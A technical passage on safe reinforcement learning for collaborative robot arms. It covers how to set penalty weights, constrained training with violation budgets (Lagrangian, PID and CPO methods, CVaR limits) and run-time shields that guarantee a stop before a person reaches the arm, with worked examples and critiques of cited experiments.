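Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's physics engine, the Open Dynamics Engine, whose calculation of contact points affects the simulated forces and speeds. This is plausible for the forces but less obvious for joint speeds, because an arm can exceed its speed limits without touching anything. Both policies trained on the same engine, so its errors would explain the result only if they harmed the penalised policy more. They could have, because that policy learned from simulated speeds and contacts that the plain reward did not include. Abbas and colleagues plan to try other engines, such as Bullet, which would test the explanation.

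Abbas and colleagues also claim that the penalised policy anticipates hazards, citing speed curves recorded during collisions. On impact, the plain policy's speed changed abruptly or not at all, while the penalised policy's speed changed more smoothly. However, the arm failed to avoid these collisions, and no person moved through the scene. To provoke failures, they had raised the work surface by 7.5 cm and enlarged the object by 0.5 cm. Unless the policy's inputs included the new height, it could not have foreseen hitting the surface. A smoother impact is still useful, but it is weak evidence that the arm would slow down for an approaching worker.

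Abbas and colleagues base their claim that the method maintains "operational efficiency" on the share of successful grasps. They do not report how long a grasp took, so their results don't show whether the penalties slowed the arm down. They also assign both policies the same safety integrity level, a grade of reliability for safety functions, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

### Pricing force when contact is intended

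Penalizing every contact makes no sense if the robot has to touch the worker. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small UR3e arm to take objects such as screws from a person's open palm. The gripper can hardly do this without touching the hand, so their reward penalizes force instead of contact.

Their limit $F_\tau$ is 50 N. The formula for the safety term has separate cases for contact below and above it, but both simplify to

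$$r_s = F_\tau - F_N,$$

where $F_N$ is the force on the hand. Gentle contact therefore earns points and hard contact loses them, and each extra newton costs the same on both sides of the limit. Nothing in this term marks 50 N as a boundary except the change of sign.

Reaching the object also earned a bonus of 500 points. In the final version, the safety term had a weight of 2, so the force would have to reach 300 N before the penalty cancelled the bonus. An engineer who only compares the bonus with the penalty will misjudge how careful the policy will be, because the arm can also collect the bonus with a gentle contact. The trade-off is between arriving sooner and arriving more softly. With the discount factor of 0.99, a delay of one step reduces the value of the bonus by about 5 points, which equals the penalty for an extra 2.5 N at this weight. Slowing down therefore increases the return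 if each extra step reduces the impact by more than about 2.5 N, assuming that the arm collects the bonus once.

Mulkana and colleagues tested five versions of the reward, each over 1,000 simulated episodes. When the reward covered only reaching, the force exceeded 50 N in 52% of episodes. Adding the force term with a weight of 1 cut this to 13%, and the task took no longer. The exchange rate between safety and speed matters only when the two conflict, and a policy that hits a hand hard for no benefit can stop doing so without slowing down.

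Doubling the weight to 2 made the motion overly conservative. Mulkana and colleagues kept the higher weight and described the desired approach more fully by adding two terms. The first penalised jerky motion but still left the approach too abrupt, so they added a second that favours large steps far from the hand and small steps close to it. With all four terms, the arm had the fastest safe completion time of the five versions, and its median peak force was below 10 N.

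This version succeeded in about 87% of the 1,000 simulated episodes. It exceeded the force limit once, which Mulkana and colleagues report as a rate of 0.2%, although one in 1,000 is 0.1%. Two constrained methods, which train against a limit on violations instead of a fixed penalty, succeeded less often. Constrained policy optimisation succeeded in 33% of episodes and had seven violations, while a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic succeeded in 56% and had one. The comparison somewhat favours the penalties, because Mulkana and colleagues tuned their reward over five versions and describe no similar tuning for the other two methods.

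The simulated hand was a flat 0.5 kg plate. The policy received the hand's position but not its velocity, which the policy would need to detect an approaching hand.

Once real people took part, Mulkana and colleagues supplemented the reward with a filter that smooths the policy's commands and then scales down any speed at which the gripper's kinetic energy would exceed 0.30 J. They put the moving mass at 0.93 kg, which caps the speed at about 0.80 m/s. That mass is worth checking, because the arm that Thumm and colleagues tested had a reflected mass of 4.26 kg. At 0.80 m/s, such an arm would carry about 1.4 J, nearly three times the 0.49 J they list for a blunt contact with the hand.

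Twelve people took part in 360 handovers with five objects. The peak force stayed below 7 N in 95% of the trials and below 10 N in all of them. The filter was on throughout, so these results don't show how the policy would have behaved alone. Mulkana and colleagues state that the unfiltered policy could not guarantee safety in simulation when its actions included randomness. They also told the participants to be cautious, and some participants adjusted their hands to complete the pickup. In a separate test of 30 reaches, only half ended within 1 cm of the target.

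### When a penalty is enough, and how to set it

A penalty is enough when occasional violations are tolerable, such as jerky motion, nudging a part or triggering a run-time filter. It is also enough for making contact gentler than a separately enforced limit requires, as in the handovers. A limit that protects the worker from injury has to hold on every movement, so a penalty is not enough for it.

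To set a penalty weight, the engineer should first convert it into working time, because a production manager and a safety engineer can argue about whether one violation equals 2 seconds but not about whether the weight should be 10. The conversion has to include every term that changes when the arm moves faster, such as a distance penalty or the discount on a later bonus, and the engineer has to redo it whenever the control rate or the task reward changes.

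A collision that ends the episode also avoids the penalties for the remaining steps, so the collision penalty has to exceed their total. If each step subtracts 1 point and an episode lasts up to 100 steps, a collision penalty above 100 points is enough.

Next, the engineer can train with a weight of zero, raise it in stages, and plot violations against cycle time. As in the handover experiment, the first increase may remove most of the violations without lengthening the cycle. After that, each further reduction lowers output, and someone has to decide how much output to give up. Each setting needs several training runs with different random seeds, because two runs with identical weights can produce different policies. Changing one weight at a time also avoids the problem with the six simultaneous penalties used by Abbas and colleagues.

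A graded penalty usually makes it easier for the learner to work out which states are unsafe. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* points out that with a yes-or-no cost, the learner has to visit many unsafe states before it can estimate where they are. The paper instead uses knowledge of the task to measure the risk close to those states, so the learner gets some information before it reaches them.

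Copying a published reward function requires checking the signs of its penalties. Abbas and colleagues list their penalties as negative numbers, but their formula subtracts them. Mulkana and colleagues describe their jerk term as a penalty, but their formula adds it with a positive weight. As written, both formulas would reward what they are meant to discourage. A quick check is to run one deliberately bad movement through the reward function and see whether the score drops.

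### Signs that the weights are wrong

Freezing is the easiest failure to miss, because an arm that never moves towards the table breaks no speed limit and bumps into nobody. It can happen even with moderate penalty weights if the task reward is rare. Early in training, the arm collects penalties whenever it moves and almost never completes a pick, so standing still earns the highest total reward. Training the arm on the task in simulation first, and raising the penalties afterwards, lets it learn to earn the task reward by moving before the penalties become large. Results should always report violations alongside completed picks and cycle time.

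Milder versions are more common than a complete freeze. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios*, Iucci (2021) started with a learned controller for a mobile warehouse robot that lost efficiency by constantly slowing down. He split its reward into parts, such as distance to an obstacle, speed and direction, and trained a separate network branch to predict each one. For any action, an engineer could then see which part had led the robot to choose it. After the changes, the robot used its available actions more evenly.

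The opposite failure is a robot that keeps violating safety limits because the reward for speed outweighs the penalties. Its total reward keeps rising during training while its violations level off above zero, and those violations often occur at the same point in each cycle. In the handover experiment, the version that ignored force had the highest total reward of the five and broke the force limit in more than half of its episodes. A rising reward curve is therefore no evidence of safety. Plotting the task reward and each penalty separately shows whether the robot is gaining speed at the expense of safety.

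Some failures only appear on the real arm. In the experiments of Abbas and colleagues, speed violations were equally low for both policies in simulation but multiplied after the transfer to the real arm. A policy that has learned to move just below a simulated limit will exceed the real one if the real arm responds slightly differently. Training against a stricter limit than the real one leaves room for this difference. The first runs on the real arm should take place with nobody in reach and an independent speed limit active.

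If no fixed weight gives an acceptable result, the engineer may be specifying the wrong quantity. People who assess a robot cell can usually say how many violations they would tolerate, but not how many points to deduct for each one. An algorithm can instead take the tolerated number as input and adjust the weight during training until the policy stays within that limit.

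## Constrained reinforcement learning with a violation budget

The tolerated number of violations is the **budget**, $d$. With a budget, training becomes the search for

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of an episode under the policy $\pi$, and $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost. This is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) in mathematical form. No gain in picking speed can make up for a cost above the budget. If a cell has several limits, each can have its own cost and budget.

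Most papers discount the cost in the same way as the reward, so the total no longer equals the number of violations. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 100 steps into an episode adds only 0.37 to the total, so a budget of 0.1 would allow about 0.27 violations per episode at that step. An engineer who wants to budget violations per cycle should leave the discount out. The definition in *RBGA* (2026), a method for dexterous manipulation, allows this for episodes of limited length. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) constrained undiscounted totals in its experiments.

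### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The **Lagrangian method** turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big].$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, and it acts as a penalty on each unit of cost. Training repeats four steps:

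1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy.
2. Average their total rewards and costs to estimate $J_R$ and $J_C$.
3. Update the policy to increase $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$. Since $\lambda$ and $d$ don't change during this step, it is ordinary training with a fixed penalty.
4. Set $\lambda$ to $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d))$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

Take a budget of 0.1, a step size of 0.5 and a multiplier that starts at 0. Suppose three successive batches average 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 violations per episode. The multiplier then changes as follows:

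- $0 + 0.5 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 0.2$
- $0.2 + 0.5 \times (0.3 - 0.1) = 0.3$
- $0.3 + 0.5 \times (0.1 - 0.1) = 0.3$

The penalty grows while the cost exceeds the budget and stays constant once the two are equal. If the cost fell below 0.1, the penalty would shrink and the arm could move faster again.

If training settles, the final value of $\lambda$ tells the engineer how much reward the arm loses per unit when the budget is tightened slightly. Suppose the arm loses 1 point per step, takes five steps a second, and ends up with $\lambda = 10$. Tightening the budget by 0.01 violations per cycle then loses about 0.1 points per cycle, which makes each cycle about 0.02 seconds longer. The engineer can therefore learn the trade-off between safety and speed from training instead of having to guess it beforehand.

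### Why the multiplier overshoots

The multiplier accumulates past excesses, so in the example it reaches its highest value just as the cost meets the budget. If a multiplier of 0.3 is higher than necessary to hold the cost at 0.1, the cost keeps falling and the arm becomes slower than it needs to be.

The multiplier then comes down slowly. A cost can't be negative, so one update can lower $\lambda$ by at most $\eta d$, which is 0.05 here, whereas the first update raised it by 0.2. With a budget of 0.001, the largest decrease is 0.0005, and lowering $\lambda$ by 0.1 would take 200 updates without a violation. By the time the penalty is low enough for the arm to work at full speed, it may be too low to prevent violations, and the cycle starts again.

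Stooke and colleagues recognised this pattern as integral control, in which a controller responds only to accumulated error. They saw overshoot or oscillation in most tasks of Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots that have to reach goals without touching hazards. Their remedy is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which is common in industrial control:

$$\lambda = \max(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial).$$

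Here $\Delta = J_C - d$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running total of the excess, and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the plain method. The table uses $K_I = 0.5$ and $K_P = 1$ with the same measured costs, plus a fourth batch.

| Measured cost | Excess | $\lambda$, plain | $\lambda$, with proportional term |
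|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.275 | 0.225 |

The proportional term raises the penalty when the cost is high and lowers it as the cost falls. (In real training the costs would differ too, because the policy would respond to the larger penalty.) The derivative term can raise the penalty while the cost is still below the budget but rising.

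In experiments by Stooke and colleagues, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high over a wide range of settings. A large integral gain $K_I$ alone also suppressed the oscillation, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the robots' rewards.

Other researchers are less convinced by the PID version. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between it and the plain version on its tasks, even after considerable tuning. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, call the PID version hard to tune because it is sensitive to its three constants. They add a penalty that grows with the square of any excess over the budget, and they raise the multiplier further when the cost has risen since the last update. Apart from rounding negative values up to zero, this further increase is algebraically the same as the proportional term, and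 their method also has three constants to set. The proportional term seems worth including because it takes one line of code, but it does not replace monitoring the cost curve.

### Predicting the cost of an update

The Lagrangian method raises the penalty only after a policy has exceeded the budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO; Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) instead predicts, before adopting a new policy, how much of the budget it would use.

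The prediction uses episodes from the old policy. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the predicted reward and cost match the true ones in value and slope at the old policy. Further away they can be wrong, so each update must stay inside a **trust region**, which limits how much the action probabilities may change on average. Within that region, CPO treats reward and cost as straight-line functions of the network's parameters $\theta$. Starting from $\theta_k$, it solves

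$$\max_{\theta}\ g^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) - d + b^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k) \le \delta,$$

where $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, $H$ describes how strongly the action probabilities respond to the parameters, and $\delta$ is the size of the trust region.

If the current cost is 0.08 and the budget is 0.1, for example, the update may raise the predicted cost by at most 0.02. Among the steps that meet this condition, CPO takes the one with the largest predicted gain in reward. But if the current cost is 0.3, the trust region may contain no step that brings the predicted cost down to 0.1. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the cost fastest, called the recovery step. In either case, it shortens the step if the estimates from the collected episodes don't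 confirm the prediction.

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far one exact update can exceed the budget:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing the next action with the new policy instead of the old one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the fraction is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. Even if $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the bound on cost is 1.5, against a budget of 0.1. The bound is valid but far too loose to certify anything about a robot cell, and it applies to an update that the practical algorithm only approximates.

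In practice, CPO stays closer to the cost limit than its bound guarantees. Achiam and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that ran in circles or collected objects, and it kept the cost close to the limit throughout training. The plain Lagrangian method usually met the limit in the end, but the cost spiked during training. In one task, the Lagrangian method kept the cost roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, when the multiplier could not rise fast enough to keep up. The same problem could occur when a workbench arm discovers a faster way to pick.

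CPO did less well in later tests. In *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), it exceeded the limit in all four tasks because of approximation errors, though it earned the highest reward in two. Stooke and colleagues cite a comparison in which simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) credits CPO with maintaining safety throughout training, which is too generous given these results.

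### Limits on the worst episodes and on every state

A budget on mean violation time treats frequent short violations and rare long ones the same. Suppose policy A exceeds the contact-energy limit for 0.1 seconds in every pick, while policy B exceeds it for 2 seconds in one pick out of 20 and stays within it in the rest. Both average 0.1 seconds per pick, so either both meet the budget or neither does.

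**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) distinguishes A from B. At the 5% level, it is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, which is 0.1 seconds for A and 2 seconds for B. With a CVaR budget of 0.5 seconds, A is within budget and B exceeds it. The engineer still has to decide whether A is acceptable, since it breaks the limit in every pick.

CVaR helps only when the cost has more than two levels. Suppose the cost is 1 for any episode with a violation and 0 otherwise. If 1% of episodes contain a violation, the worst 5% of episodes have an average cost of 0.2. This is the mean cost, 0.01, divided by 0.05, so a CVaR budget below 1 is equivalent to a stricter budget on the mean.

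*Saute RL* includes measurements of the tail of the cost distribution for a simulated car that drives to goals among hazards. In the table, only the worst 10% of episodes have a cost above the 90% quantile, and only the worst 1% have a cost above the 99% quantile.

| Method | Task score | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
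| Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR constraint | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three methods that constrain the mean, the PID version had the lowest average cost but the highest 99% quantile, which was even higher than the unconstrained policy's. The CVaR constraint removed most of the cost, but the worst 1% of episodes still had costs above 39. Sauté, the paper's proposed method, adds the remaining budget to the policy's inputs, so the policy can become more conservative as the budget runs out. These figures come from training episodes, including those run with early policies, so they probably overstate the cost of each method's final policy.

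Tail constraints are harder to train because the algorithm has to estimate the distribution of the cost, not only its mean, and a batch of 100 episodes contains only five from the worst 5%. *TRC* (2023) combines a CVaR constraint with a trust region like CPO's, and *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes a version based on soft actor-critic. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, considered CVaR for a cobot but rejected it because of the added complexity and tuning.

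A **state-wise constraint** is stricter and limits the cost at every step. *MDPO* (2026) combines a state-wise limit with a cumulative budget for violations over the whole task in dexterous manipulation. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) notes that some methods learn a multiplier that depends on the state. The penalty can then be high when a hand is next to the gripper and low when the worker is across the room.

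If costs are never negative, setting the ordinary budget to zero is in principle a simpler way to get the same result, because the expected sum of costs is zero only if violations have zero probability. In training, though, the plain multiplier can never decrease when $d = 0$. It rises with every violation, including those caused by a simulated worker who runs into the arm, until the arm hardly moves. Even a state-wise constraint is only a target for the learner during training, so the cell needs a run-time filter to enforce a limit at each step on the real arm.

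### What a budget means in production

A policy that meets a budget of 0.1 violations per cycle can still break the limit 100 times a day if the arm runs 1,000 cycles a day. If a violation means striking a worker's hand too hard, any acceptable budget would be too low to check in simulation in a reasonable time.

The average also depends on the mix of situations in training. If a simulated worker reaches into the arm's path in one episode out of ten, a policy that breaks the limit once in each of those episodes, and never in the others, averages 0.1 violations per episode. It meets the budget even though it fails every time a worker reaches in.

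In theory, the policy is guaranteed to stay within the violation budget only once training converges. Stooke and colleagues point out that the convergence proofs need the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so many policies may exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect. These violations injure no one in a simulator, but if the cost is still oscillating when training ends, the saved policy may be one that exceeds the budget.

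Violation rates are also hard to measure when the budget is small. With a true rate of 0.001 violations per episode, about 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no violation, so the algorithm usually has no information about which actions to avoid. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001, the engineer needs about 3,000 test episodes without a violation. For a rate of one in a million, the engineer needs about 3 million.

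The budget applies to the simulated arm and worker. A low violation count in simulation may not carry over to the real arm, as the speed violations in Abbas and colleagues' experiments showed.

These objections rule out the budget as a safety guarantee, but it is still a better way to tune training than a fixed weight. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot. With a weight of 1, the robot accumulated massive costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. CPO found a workable trade-off without a search. A budget also keeps its meaning when someone changes the reward. If an engineer multiplies all task rewards by ten, a fixed penalty becomes ten times weaker in comparison, whereas the best policy within a budget stays the same. (The multiplier does have to grow tenfold to get there, so the tuning constants may need adjusting.)

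A robot can also have a separate budget for each kind of unwanted behaviour. In *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026), a mobile robot follows one person through a crowd. It has separate costs for losing the person, coming too close to other people and coming too close to obstacles, each with its own threshold.

If a run-time filter turns each of the 100 daily violations into a 3-second stop, the stops take five minutes of production time a day. Halving the budget would recover two and a half minutes, minus any time the arm loses by moving more carefully. With a filter, the budget should count interventions rather than violations, because the filter has to act before the limit is broken.

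### Experiments on robot arms

The most relevant experiment is the one by Lee and colleagues, who work for the cobot manufacturer Neuromeka. They trained a policy for the company's Indy7 arm to reach target positions without hitting anything, using a single depth camera beside the table. Each of four costs is 1 at any step in which the arm breaks the corresponding limit:

- the robot's body collides with something
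- the area around the tool comes within 2.5 cm of an obstacle while tool contact is forbidden
- the gripper moves faster than 0.5 m/s
- a joint exceeds 80% of its speed limit.

The training algorithm, penalised proximal policy optimisation, adds a penalty only for the part of the cost that exceeds the budget. All training took place in simulation. On the arm, a second network estimates the risk of a future collision. While the estimate is below 0.8, a conventional controller refines the policy's output for precision, and above 0.8 the policy moves the arm directly.

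In simulations totaling 20,000 episodes of 10 seconds each, when tool contact was forbidden, the arm reached its target in 67% of episodes and its body collided in 0.42%. When tool contact was allowed, those rates were 83% and 0.82%. At these rates, an eight-hour shift of 10-second cycles would include about 12 body collisions with tool contact forbidden and 24 with it allowed. Lee and colleagues don't report the budgets they set, so readers can't tell whether the policy met them.

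Safety in the same experiment also depended on perception. A constraint can't prevent a collision with something that the policy fails to detect. The policy's inputs came from a network that had already learned to reconstruct obstacles from the camera's partial view. When Lee and colleagues instead trained everything together from scratch with the same algorithm, collisions rose from 0.42% to 2.5% and successes fell from 67% to 10%.

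They also simulated an obstacle that moved into the arm's path, with 50 trials per condition. The arm never hit a stationary obstacle, but it collided in 6% of trials when the obstacle moved at 0.2 m/s and in 36% at 0.4 m/s, a quarter of the walking speed used in the robot standards. A classical method that treats obstacles as sources of repelling force did about as well with a learned model of the obstacles (8% and 38%), and better when it knew their exact position (2% and 18%). Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, but the constrained policy had no clear advantage over the older method, and a worker's hand can move several times faster than the obstacle did.

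In the simulated handovers of Mulkana and colleagues, CPO and the Lagrangian method succeeded far less often than the hand-tuned reward. CPO was the fastest of the three, at 0.35 seconds per handover, compared with 0.50 for the hand-tuned policy and 1.08 for the Lagrangian policy, which also moved about four times as jerkily as the hand-tuned one. Mulkana and colleagues don't state the budget for either method, and an overly strict budget could explain why the Lagrangian policy was slow. The results suggest that the rest of the reward still needs careful design when a constraint is added, but they can't settle which approach is better.

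Ding and colleagues trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a real arm that assembles gears. They report substantially more successful assemblies and lower peak contact forces. Gear assembly is a fair test of force limits, but it doesn't test how the policy handles unpredictable movement. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, a human operator corrects the robot during training. The constraint governs how closely the policy should follow those corrections, and is not a safety limit. The method reached a 90% success rate at least 50% faster than an earlier one, which suggests that constrained training is practical on a real arm.

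None of these experiments had a person work beside an arm running a policy trained under a safety budget. The 12 participants in the handover trials worked with the hand-tuned policy and a filter. The closest example Mulkana and colleagues cite is a robot that helps people get dressed and is trained with force thresholds, but they doubt it would generalise to precise, direct contact. The case for constrained training on cobots therefore rests on simulations and on tasks without people.

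### Choosing the cost, the budget and the algorithm

The cost should count the event that the engineer wants to make rarer. For intended contact, Zhang and colleagues recommend limits on the force, how fast it rises and its total impulse, with stricter values for fragile regions. Limits with the same consequence, such as a stop by the filter, can share one cost and one budget, which avoids training extra critics (networks that predict future cost). *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that every extra cost needs its own critic, and that off-the-shelf training code doesn't support this.

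An engineer can set the budget from the number of stops the cell can tolerate per shift. An eight-hour shift of 10-second cycles has 2,880 cycles, so a limit of 10 stops gives a budget of about 0.0035 per cycle. If the worker reaches into the arm's path in one cycle out of ten and all stops happen in those cycles, the engineer can train only on them with a budget of 0.035. Violations are then frequent enough to learn from, and episodes without a reach don't dilute the average. The budget should be somewhat lower than the calculated value to allow for differences between the simulator and the real arm.

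If violations are still too rare to measure, a wider safety margin in the cost makes them more frequent. Achiam and colleagues similarly added to the cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, which gave the learner a signal before a violation occurred.

Training one policy on the cost alone, while still requiring it to complete the pick, shows roughly how low the cost can go and whether the budget is achievable. If even that policy exceeds the budget, the simulated worker may be causing violations that no action could prevent, and the cost definition needs correcting first.

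If a production line has a fixed pace, such as one part every 12 seconds, the engineer can swap the objective and the constraint, minimising violations subject to a limit on cycle time. The person-following robot's designers did part of this when they made following the person a constraint.

No algorithm is established as the best for robot arms. *CSPO* (2026) compares its method with 11 others on nine simulated tasks, five in locomotion and four in navigation, none of which involves a workbench. A reasonable start is a Lagrangian version of whichever algorithm already solves the task, with the proportional term added. It is easy to implement, and the evidence for more complicated methods is mixed. CPO is worth trying if cost spikes during training are a problem. A CVaR constraint is worth trying if the cost is graded and a few severe violations would be worse than many slight ones.

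During training, the engineer should plot the cost and the multiplier together. If the multiplier keeps rising, the budget is usually too strict to meet, and if it stays at zero, the budget has no effect. If both curves oscillate regularly, the engineer should increase the proportional term. Reducing the step size instead would make the oscillations larger and slower. After training, the engineer should freeze the chosen policy and measure its violations on new episodes, because the policy with the lowest training cost may have been measured on an easy batch.

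## Shields that keep a verified stop available

A violation budget only holds on average, so enforcing a limit at every step requires a run-time filter. A shield is a run-time filter that replaces an unverified action with a manoeuvre already verified as safe, which for an arm on a workbench is usually a full stop.

### From finite worlds to robot arms

Shields come from formal methods, a branch of computer science that uses mathematics to prove how a system will behave. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought them into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They computed a shield before training, using a safety rule written in formal logic and a coarse model of how the environment may react.

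One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the tank may gain 6 litres before the valve can close, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres.

The algorithm finds such thresholds by treating control as a game. The environment makes any move that the model allows, the controller responds, and the controller loses if the system becomes unsafe. The algorithm computes all the states from which the controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of those states. The game for the tank had 602 states.

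In simulated grid worlds, one of which contained a moving opponent, learners with a shield never broke the safety rules and tended to learn faster than learners without one. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback is that the method needs a model of the environment. The guarantee also holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. The algorithm that builds the shield counts any behavior the model excludes as a win, so the shield needs no safe response to it.

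This method does not scale to a robot arm. Six joints with 100 positions and 100 speeds each have $10^{24}$ combinations, even before the model includes a person. Later methods therefore verify whole motions instead of listing states. One of them, Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard, as described by Zhang and colleagues, computes in advance the space that a family of motions can sweep, then replaces the learner's plan with the nearest safe one at run time. According to Thumm and Althoff, it was designed and tested only for static surroundings. Some newer work has a similar restriction. *X-Safe* (2026), for example, presents a safeguard for robot arms with probabilistic guarantees, but only for surroundings that hardly move.

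Thumm and Althoff made the problem manageable near a moving person by using only part of the full set of safe states. Their shield only ensures that the arm can always stop before anyone reaches it. This is quick to check, but it blocks motions that would be safe because the arm could dodge.

### One cycle of the shield

Every 200 ms, the policy outputs a target for each joint, at most 0.4 rad from the joint's current position. At its top speed of 2 rad/s, a joint covers exactly that distance in 200 ms, so a new target normally arrives before the arm has to slow down for the old one. The shield runs every 4 ms, or 50 times per target. In each cycle, it does the following:

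1. It takes the next 4 ms of the **intended trajectory**, the planned motion towards the target.
2. It adds a **failsafe trajectory**, which brakes the arm from the end of those 4 ms to a standstill.
3. It computes the robot's **reachable set**, the space that the links may occupy during this combined motion.
4. It computes the person's reachable set, the space that any part of the body could occupy before the arm is at rest.
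5. If the two sets do not meet, the arm carries out the intended 4 ms. Otherwise, it follows the last failsafe trajectory that passed the check.

The shield works one cycle ahead, so the arm never has to wait for a result. It plans the failsafe trajectory along the same path as the intended one and changes only the speed, so a braking arm never swerves into space it was not already heading for.

A failed check often causes only a brief slowdown. While the arm brakes, the shield keeps testing new intended motions from the slower state, and the arm resumes as soon as one passes. A slower arm needs less time to stop, so the person has less time to approach and both reachable sets shrink. The arm can therefore work close to a person at low speed.

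The high frequency also helps, because a shield that checked only every 200 ms would have to allow for a person moving another 0.32 m at 1.6 m/s.

To compare the sets quickly, the program represents each robot link and body part as a round-ended capsule. Two capsules overlap if the distance between their central lines is less than the sum of their radii. In its simplest form, the capsule around a body part has the radius

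$$r(t) = r_0 + \delta + v_h(\Delta t + t)$$

at a time $t$ after the program receives a measurement. Here $r_0$ is the radius that encloses the body part itself. The bounds on measurement error ($\delta$), sensor delay ($\Delta t$) and human speed ($v_h$) are the same as in the separation calculation.

Thumm and Althoff describe a check that compares the space the arm sweeps over the whole stop with the space the person could reach in that time. This check can reject a motion because the arm is now at a point that the person's hand could reach only 0.2 s later. The later version by Thumm and colleagues avoids such false alarms by dividing the motion into short intervals and comparing the two spaces within each one.

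The table is not part of this comparison. If a target would make the arm collide with the table, Thumm and Althoff's program draws random targets until it finds one that would not.

### How long the stop takes

For ordinary motion, Thumm and Althoff limit each joint's acceleration to 2 rad/s² and its jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) to 15 rad/s³, which is gentle on the joints. They let the failsafe stop go up to the manufacturer's physical limits of 10 rad/s² and 400 rad/s³.

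Suppose a joint turns at a constant 2 rad/s when the stop begins. The deceleration takes $10/400 = 0.025$ s to build up to its maximum and another 0.025 s to fade at the end. The joint therefore stops after

$$T = \frac{v}{a} + \frac{a}{j} = \frac{2}{10} + \frac{10}{400} = 0.225\ \text{s}.$$

In that time, a person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.36 m. With the gentle limits, the stop would take about 1.13 s and the person would cover 1.8 m, so the shield would have to stop the arm whenever anyone stood at the table. The separate, harder braking limits therefore make close work possible.

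The same formula applies to stops from lower speeds. The last column applies when only one joint moves and the gripper is 0.8 m from that joint's axis.

| Joint speed | Time to stop | Person at 1.6 m/s covers | Person at 2 m/s covers | Gripper covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rad/s | 0.225 s | 0.36 m | 0.45 m | 0.18 m |
| 1 rad/s | 0.125 s | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 0.05 m |
| 0.5 rad/s | 0.075 s | 0.12 m | 0.15 m | 0.02 m |

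The required gap is larger than these distances. For example, a hand might be enclosed in a capsule of 0.10 m radius, with a measurement error of 0.02 m and a sensor delay of 0.03 s. If the person moves at 1.6 m/s, the capsule grows to a radius of $0.10 + 0.02 + 1.6 \times 0.255 = 0.53$ m for a stop from 2 rad/s, but only to 0.29 m for a stop from 0.5 rad/s. The gripper's own travel and thickness must be added to this radius.

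### Why the guarantee lasts

A single check covers a fraction of a second, but the guarantee has to hold for a whole shift. Thumm and Althoff extend the guarantee by induction, showing that if a property holds at one step, it also holds at the next.

The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose it begins a cycle with a verified stop available. If the new check succeeds, the arm makes its 4 ms step, and the stop that follows that step is available for the next cycle. If the check fails, the arm carries out the next 4 ms of the old stop, and the rest of that stop remains available. Either way, the arm begins the next cycle with a verified stop, and the same reasoning applies again.

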